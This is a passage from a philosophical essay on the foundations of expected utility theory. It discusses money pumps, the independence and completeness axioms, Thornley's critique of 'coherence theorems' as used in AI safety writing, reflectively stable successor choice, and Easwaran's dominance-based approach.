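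But an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also refuses, and it obeys independence. A reader therefore argued that the growth-maximiser has an ordinary utility function and merely adapts its strategy to the game. The author answered that the growth-maximiser and the log-utility agent agree only when wealth multiplies. When bets add or subtract fixed sums, ergodicity economics values money linearly, so the ranking of two gambles can depend on what process accompanies them. Another reader asked for a case in which the agent carries on with its plan even though it would want to change course if it reconsidered halfway. The essay contains no such case. An agent can avoid exploitation without obeying independence, as the essay claims, but the essay's main example may not be such an agent.

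The two sides also disagreed about the best-known violation of independence, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer 1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. The second pair is the same as the first, except that both options replace an 89% chance of 1 million with an 89% chance of nothing. Thornley suggested that disappointment makes getting nothing worse when one was nearly sure of a million. On that view, getting nothing with the extra disappointment is a different outcome, so these people don't violate independence.

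The author objected that if any feeling or circumstance can be part of an outcome, no behaviour could violate the axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers this objection by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Behaviour can then violate the axiom, but this approach requires a view about what is worth caring about, which expected utility theory was supposed to leave open. One reader proposed a test that avoids the issue: the money goes to a charity, and the person choosing never learns the result, so they can't be disappointed. Another reader replied that they would still choose as Allais described.

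### An egg, an album and a missing theorem

Gustafsson's case for independence assumes completeness. Thornley, who had defended independence in that exchange, thinks the case for expected utility fails at this assumption. Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker derive expected utility from axioms, without reference to dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem concerns dominated options, but it assumes that preferences are complete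 and transitive.

A reader objected that, by the same reasoning, one could deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since people dispute their assumptions too. Thornley replied that the post used earlier writers' definition, under which the theorem itself must connect failing to maximise expected utility with pursuing dominated strategies. The more important question is whether an agent with incomplete preferences will actually pursue such strategies.

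Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between the two, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap in their preferences, because if they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar. Someone with such a gap can lose money by trading the egg for the album, and then the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they end up with the same egg and a dollar less.

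To prevent this, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the person then keeps the album, which doesn't go against their preferences because they do not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the policy never forces agents to act against their preferences, provided their strict preferences are transitive, they know what offers are coming and they can predict their own choices. Such agents turn down an option only if they can later get something that isn't worse. The policy allows them to choose that outcome or anything they prefer to it.

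*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a more elaborate pump against people with gaps in their preferences. Someone who owns the egg gets up to four offers, which stop as soon as they accept one:

1. Keep the egg and pay 1 dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay 2 dollars.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay 1 dollar.

At the last offer, they might pay a dollar for the album, because they have no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar. Refusing the free album at the third offer therefore risks paying for it later, so a cautious person would accept it. At the second offer, they might pay 2 dollars for the egg, because they have no preference between the egg minus 2 dollars and the album. Refusing to pay 1 dollar at the first offer therefore risks paying 2, so they pay 1 dollar for an egg they could have kept by refusing all four offers.

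Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. Someone who has refused the free album will not pay $1 for it, and someone who has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not pay $2. Gustafsson objects that the free album is gone by the last offer, so it is hard to see why taking the album minus a dollar would be irrational. This resembles the objection to resolute choice, but it is weaker here because the policy only decides between options that the person's preferences leave open. Both philosophers may be right, because Gustafsson asks what rationality permits and Thornley asks what a capable agent will do. Such an agent can adopt the policy even if rationality does not require it.

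A stronger reply is that the policy gradually closes the gaps. Someone who once gave up the egg for the album and follows the policy for life can never again take the egg minus a dollar over the album, although they still have no preference between the two. They come to behave like someone with more complete preferences. But which way each gap closes depends on the order of the offers, so two people who start with the same preferences can end up with opposite habits. This does not show that their preferences should have been complete from the start.

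The policy protects only agents that can recognise a worse option. An agent that has not noticed that Y is the square of X may turn down a free ticket on "Y is 1" and then pay a dollar for a ticket on "X is not 0", even though the two tickets always pay the same amount. Thornley does not count such a loss against the agent's preferences, since it results from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability.

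### Choosing a successor

An April 2026 post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, gives an argument that does not involve dealers or money. A leader faces a list of options, each of which is a lottery over the same finite set of outcomes. The post calls the leader's behaviour consequentialist if it depends only on the list, so a leader who always takes the first option counts. The leader must also choose a successor, who will face one of several lists, each with a known probability. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would choose as the leader would from each of these lists, the leader's choice of successor has the same result as appointing that candidate.

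The person who paid the dealer fails this test. Suppose that with probability 2/3 the successor will choose between 1 million for certain and a 1/2 chance of 3 million, and will otherwise get nothing. One candidate would take the million, as the leader would, and the other would gamble. The leader is therefore choosing between a 2/3 chance of 1 million with the first candidate and a 1/3 chance of 3 million with the second. The leader prefers the 1/3 chance of 3 million, and so appoints the candidate who would choose differently from the leader.

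The post proves that consequentialist leaders are reflectively stable if and only if they maximise expected utility, with further utility functions to break any ties. The proof treats lotteries as points in space. Suppose the leader could have moved from its chosen lottery in some direction in one situation, and in the opposite direction in another. Then two succession problems can have identical lists of lotteries but require different choices for stability, and a leader who responds only to the list can't make both. The moves the leader declines must therefore all lie on or to one side of a flat surface, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives the utilities. Repeating the argument within the surface gives the tie-breakers. These can work like the ranked lists of probabilities described earlier, so the theorem does not need continuity.

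This result does not refute McClennen or Thornley. Their agents' choices depend on what they planned or turned down earlier, so they are not consequentialist in the post's sense. The theorem also requires the leader to have a response to every possible list. If "climb the mountain" is an action, no outcome can include staying at home, since some list would then guarantee that climbing results in staying at home. Savage's impossible acts raise the same problem.

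As the post acknowledges, the leader is also given the lotteries, whereas real agents must work them out. An agent that assigns probability 0.35 to the impossible pair (1, 0) can be perfectly stable, always choosing successors that share its mistake. It will still buy X at 0.6 and sell Y at 0.5.

### Two copies and three buttons

Independence is plausible because only one branch of a lottery will happen, so what would have happened in the other seems irrelevant. In 2009 Wei Dai pointed out that this argument assumes the lottery's probability is about which possible world is actual. People can also be uncertain about where, when or who they are within a world. Both branches may then be real, and what happens in one can change the value of what happens in the other.

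In Dai's example, someone makes a copy of you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a working vaccine. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. Since you and the copy think alike, you both press the same button. Pressing A or B then succeeds with probability 1/2, while pressing C is certain to succeed.

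From inside the room, you are equally likely to be the original or the copy, so button C looks like an even lottery between vaccine A and vaccine B. The two vaccines are equally good, so by independence this lottery is as good as one between B and B, which is just B. But C is clearly better than B. The axiom fails because the value of getting vaccine A depends on what the other person gets.

A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* gives the standard reply that such an agent still obeys independence when it compares whole policies. "We both press A" leads to success with probability 1/2 and "we both press C" with probability 1. These are ordinary lotteries over what happens in the world, and the agent can rank them by expected utility. But the agent then no longer uses the probability of being the original to make its decision, as Dai had noted.

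Vladimir Nesov replied to Dai that ordinary uncertainty can cause the same trouble if possible worlds influence each other. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks someone for a dollar however it lands. It also fines them a million dollars if it predicted that they would have refused had the coin landed the other way. Once the coin has landed, paying costs a dollar and changes nothing else. But someone whose policy is to refuse loses a million dollars, while someone whose policy is to pay loses only one.

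Again, expected utility can rank the policies, but this shows only that independence is possible for policies, not that rationality requires it. Hammond's argument applies only to an agent who reconsiders at each stage and looks only at what can still happen, not to someone who chooses a single policy at the start. In a 2022 comment quoted in the essay, Scott Garrabrant concluded that expected utility maximisation itself is a mistake, after finding that every argument for it assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once they have observed that those worlds are not actual.

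The policy reply also requires the agent to know how its choice relates to its copy's. The two button presses are logically related quantities, since identical reasoning from identical inputs must give identical results. Suppose the agent misses this and thinks the copy is equally likely to get either vaccine whatever the agent does. Each button then seems to succeed with probability 3/4, because there is a 1/2 chance that the two get different vaccines, which guarantees success, and a 1/2 chance of success otherwise. The agent therefore sees no reason to press C, even though nothing is wrong with its preferences over policies.

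### What would the axioms justify?

Even if rational preferences must satisfy every axiom, it does not follow that people should have probabilities and maximise expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) examines whether money pump arguments can support expected utility as a general decision rule. Representation theorems show that preferences satisfying the axioms fit some probabilities and utilities, but the rule concerns the beliefs and desires the agent already has.

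Lyle Zynda illustrated this gap in 2000 with an agent that ranks options by expected utility. He replaced each of the agent's probabilities P with 9P + 1, so that its beliefs run from 1 to 10. If the three possible pairs for X and Y have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the new numbers are 3.25, 5.5 and 3.25. These break the addition rule, because "Y is 1" gets 5.5 although the numbers for its two parts add up to 6.5. But an agent that subtracts 1 from each number before using it as a weight ranks every option as before. The same preferences therefore fit beliefs that are not probabilities, together with a rule that is not expected utility. A critic could object that this only changes the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If so, the addition rule holds partly because of the scale theorists chose, and preferences alone cannot show that an agent's beliefs must obey it.

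Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief are nor justify the rules about them. If a degree of belief is whatever number makes expected utility fit a person's preferences, then anyone with suitable preferences has probabilities by definition, and the theorem provides no guidance. If it is a psychological state in its own right, a person could have suitable preferences while their confidence breaks the laws of probability. A reader of Grilo's summary raised a similar doubt about Hammond. Even if someone's behaviour can be described as following complete preferences, it remains open whether they should have them when they compare their options.

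Ignorance of logical relations widens this gap. Lipman's theorem showed that an agent that has not noticed the square can still have preferences that fit expected utility, as long as some of the states are impossible. The theorem gives no reason to think the agent's probabilities for those states are sensible.

### Starting from dominance

In "Decision Theory without Representation Theorems" (2014), Kenny Easwaran reversed the usual order by taking an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and asking which preferences they support. He started from the principle that an agent should prefer any option to those it dominates, then added conditions under which an agent should be indifferent. Under one of these conditions, an option stays equally good if it gains some amount of utility in one event and loses the same amount in another, equally probable event.

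Together, these principles can rank options that dominance alone cannot. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to X being −1, 0 and 1, and compares Y with a sure 0.4, both in units of utility. A coin toss splits the case where X is 0 into two, leaving four equally probable cases.

| Option | X is −1 | X is 0, heads | X is 0, tails | X is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
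| Y after one exchange | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Y after two exchanges | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each exchange moves 0.5 from one case to an equally probable one, so the agent should be indifferent between the first three rows. The third row is better than a sure 0.4 in every case. By transitivity, the agent should prefer Y to the sure 0.4, and expected utility ranks them the same way.

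The argument is weakest at the exchange, because someone who chooses as Allais described may think that a gain in a bad case matters more than an equal loss in a good one, even when both are measured in utility. Easwaran acknowledged that his assumptions are about as strong as the usual ones, but anyone who doubts one can drop it and see which preferences remain without proving a new theorem. Dominance also settles some comparisons that expected utility cannot, such as the one between Z + 2 and Z in the St Petersburg game.

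Because Easwaran starts from probabilities, his approach cannot show that an agent should have them, or correct them if they rest on a mistake. But it can guide an agent that does not know how its quantities are related, if dominance covers every case the agent has not ruled out. For an agent that has not noticed the square, Y does not dominate X, because X would pay more at (1, 0). Once the agent rules that pair out, Y dominates X, so the agent has a reason to choose Y that does not depend on the exact probability of each value.
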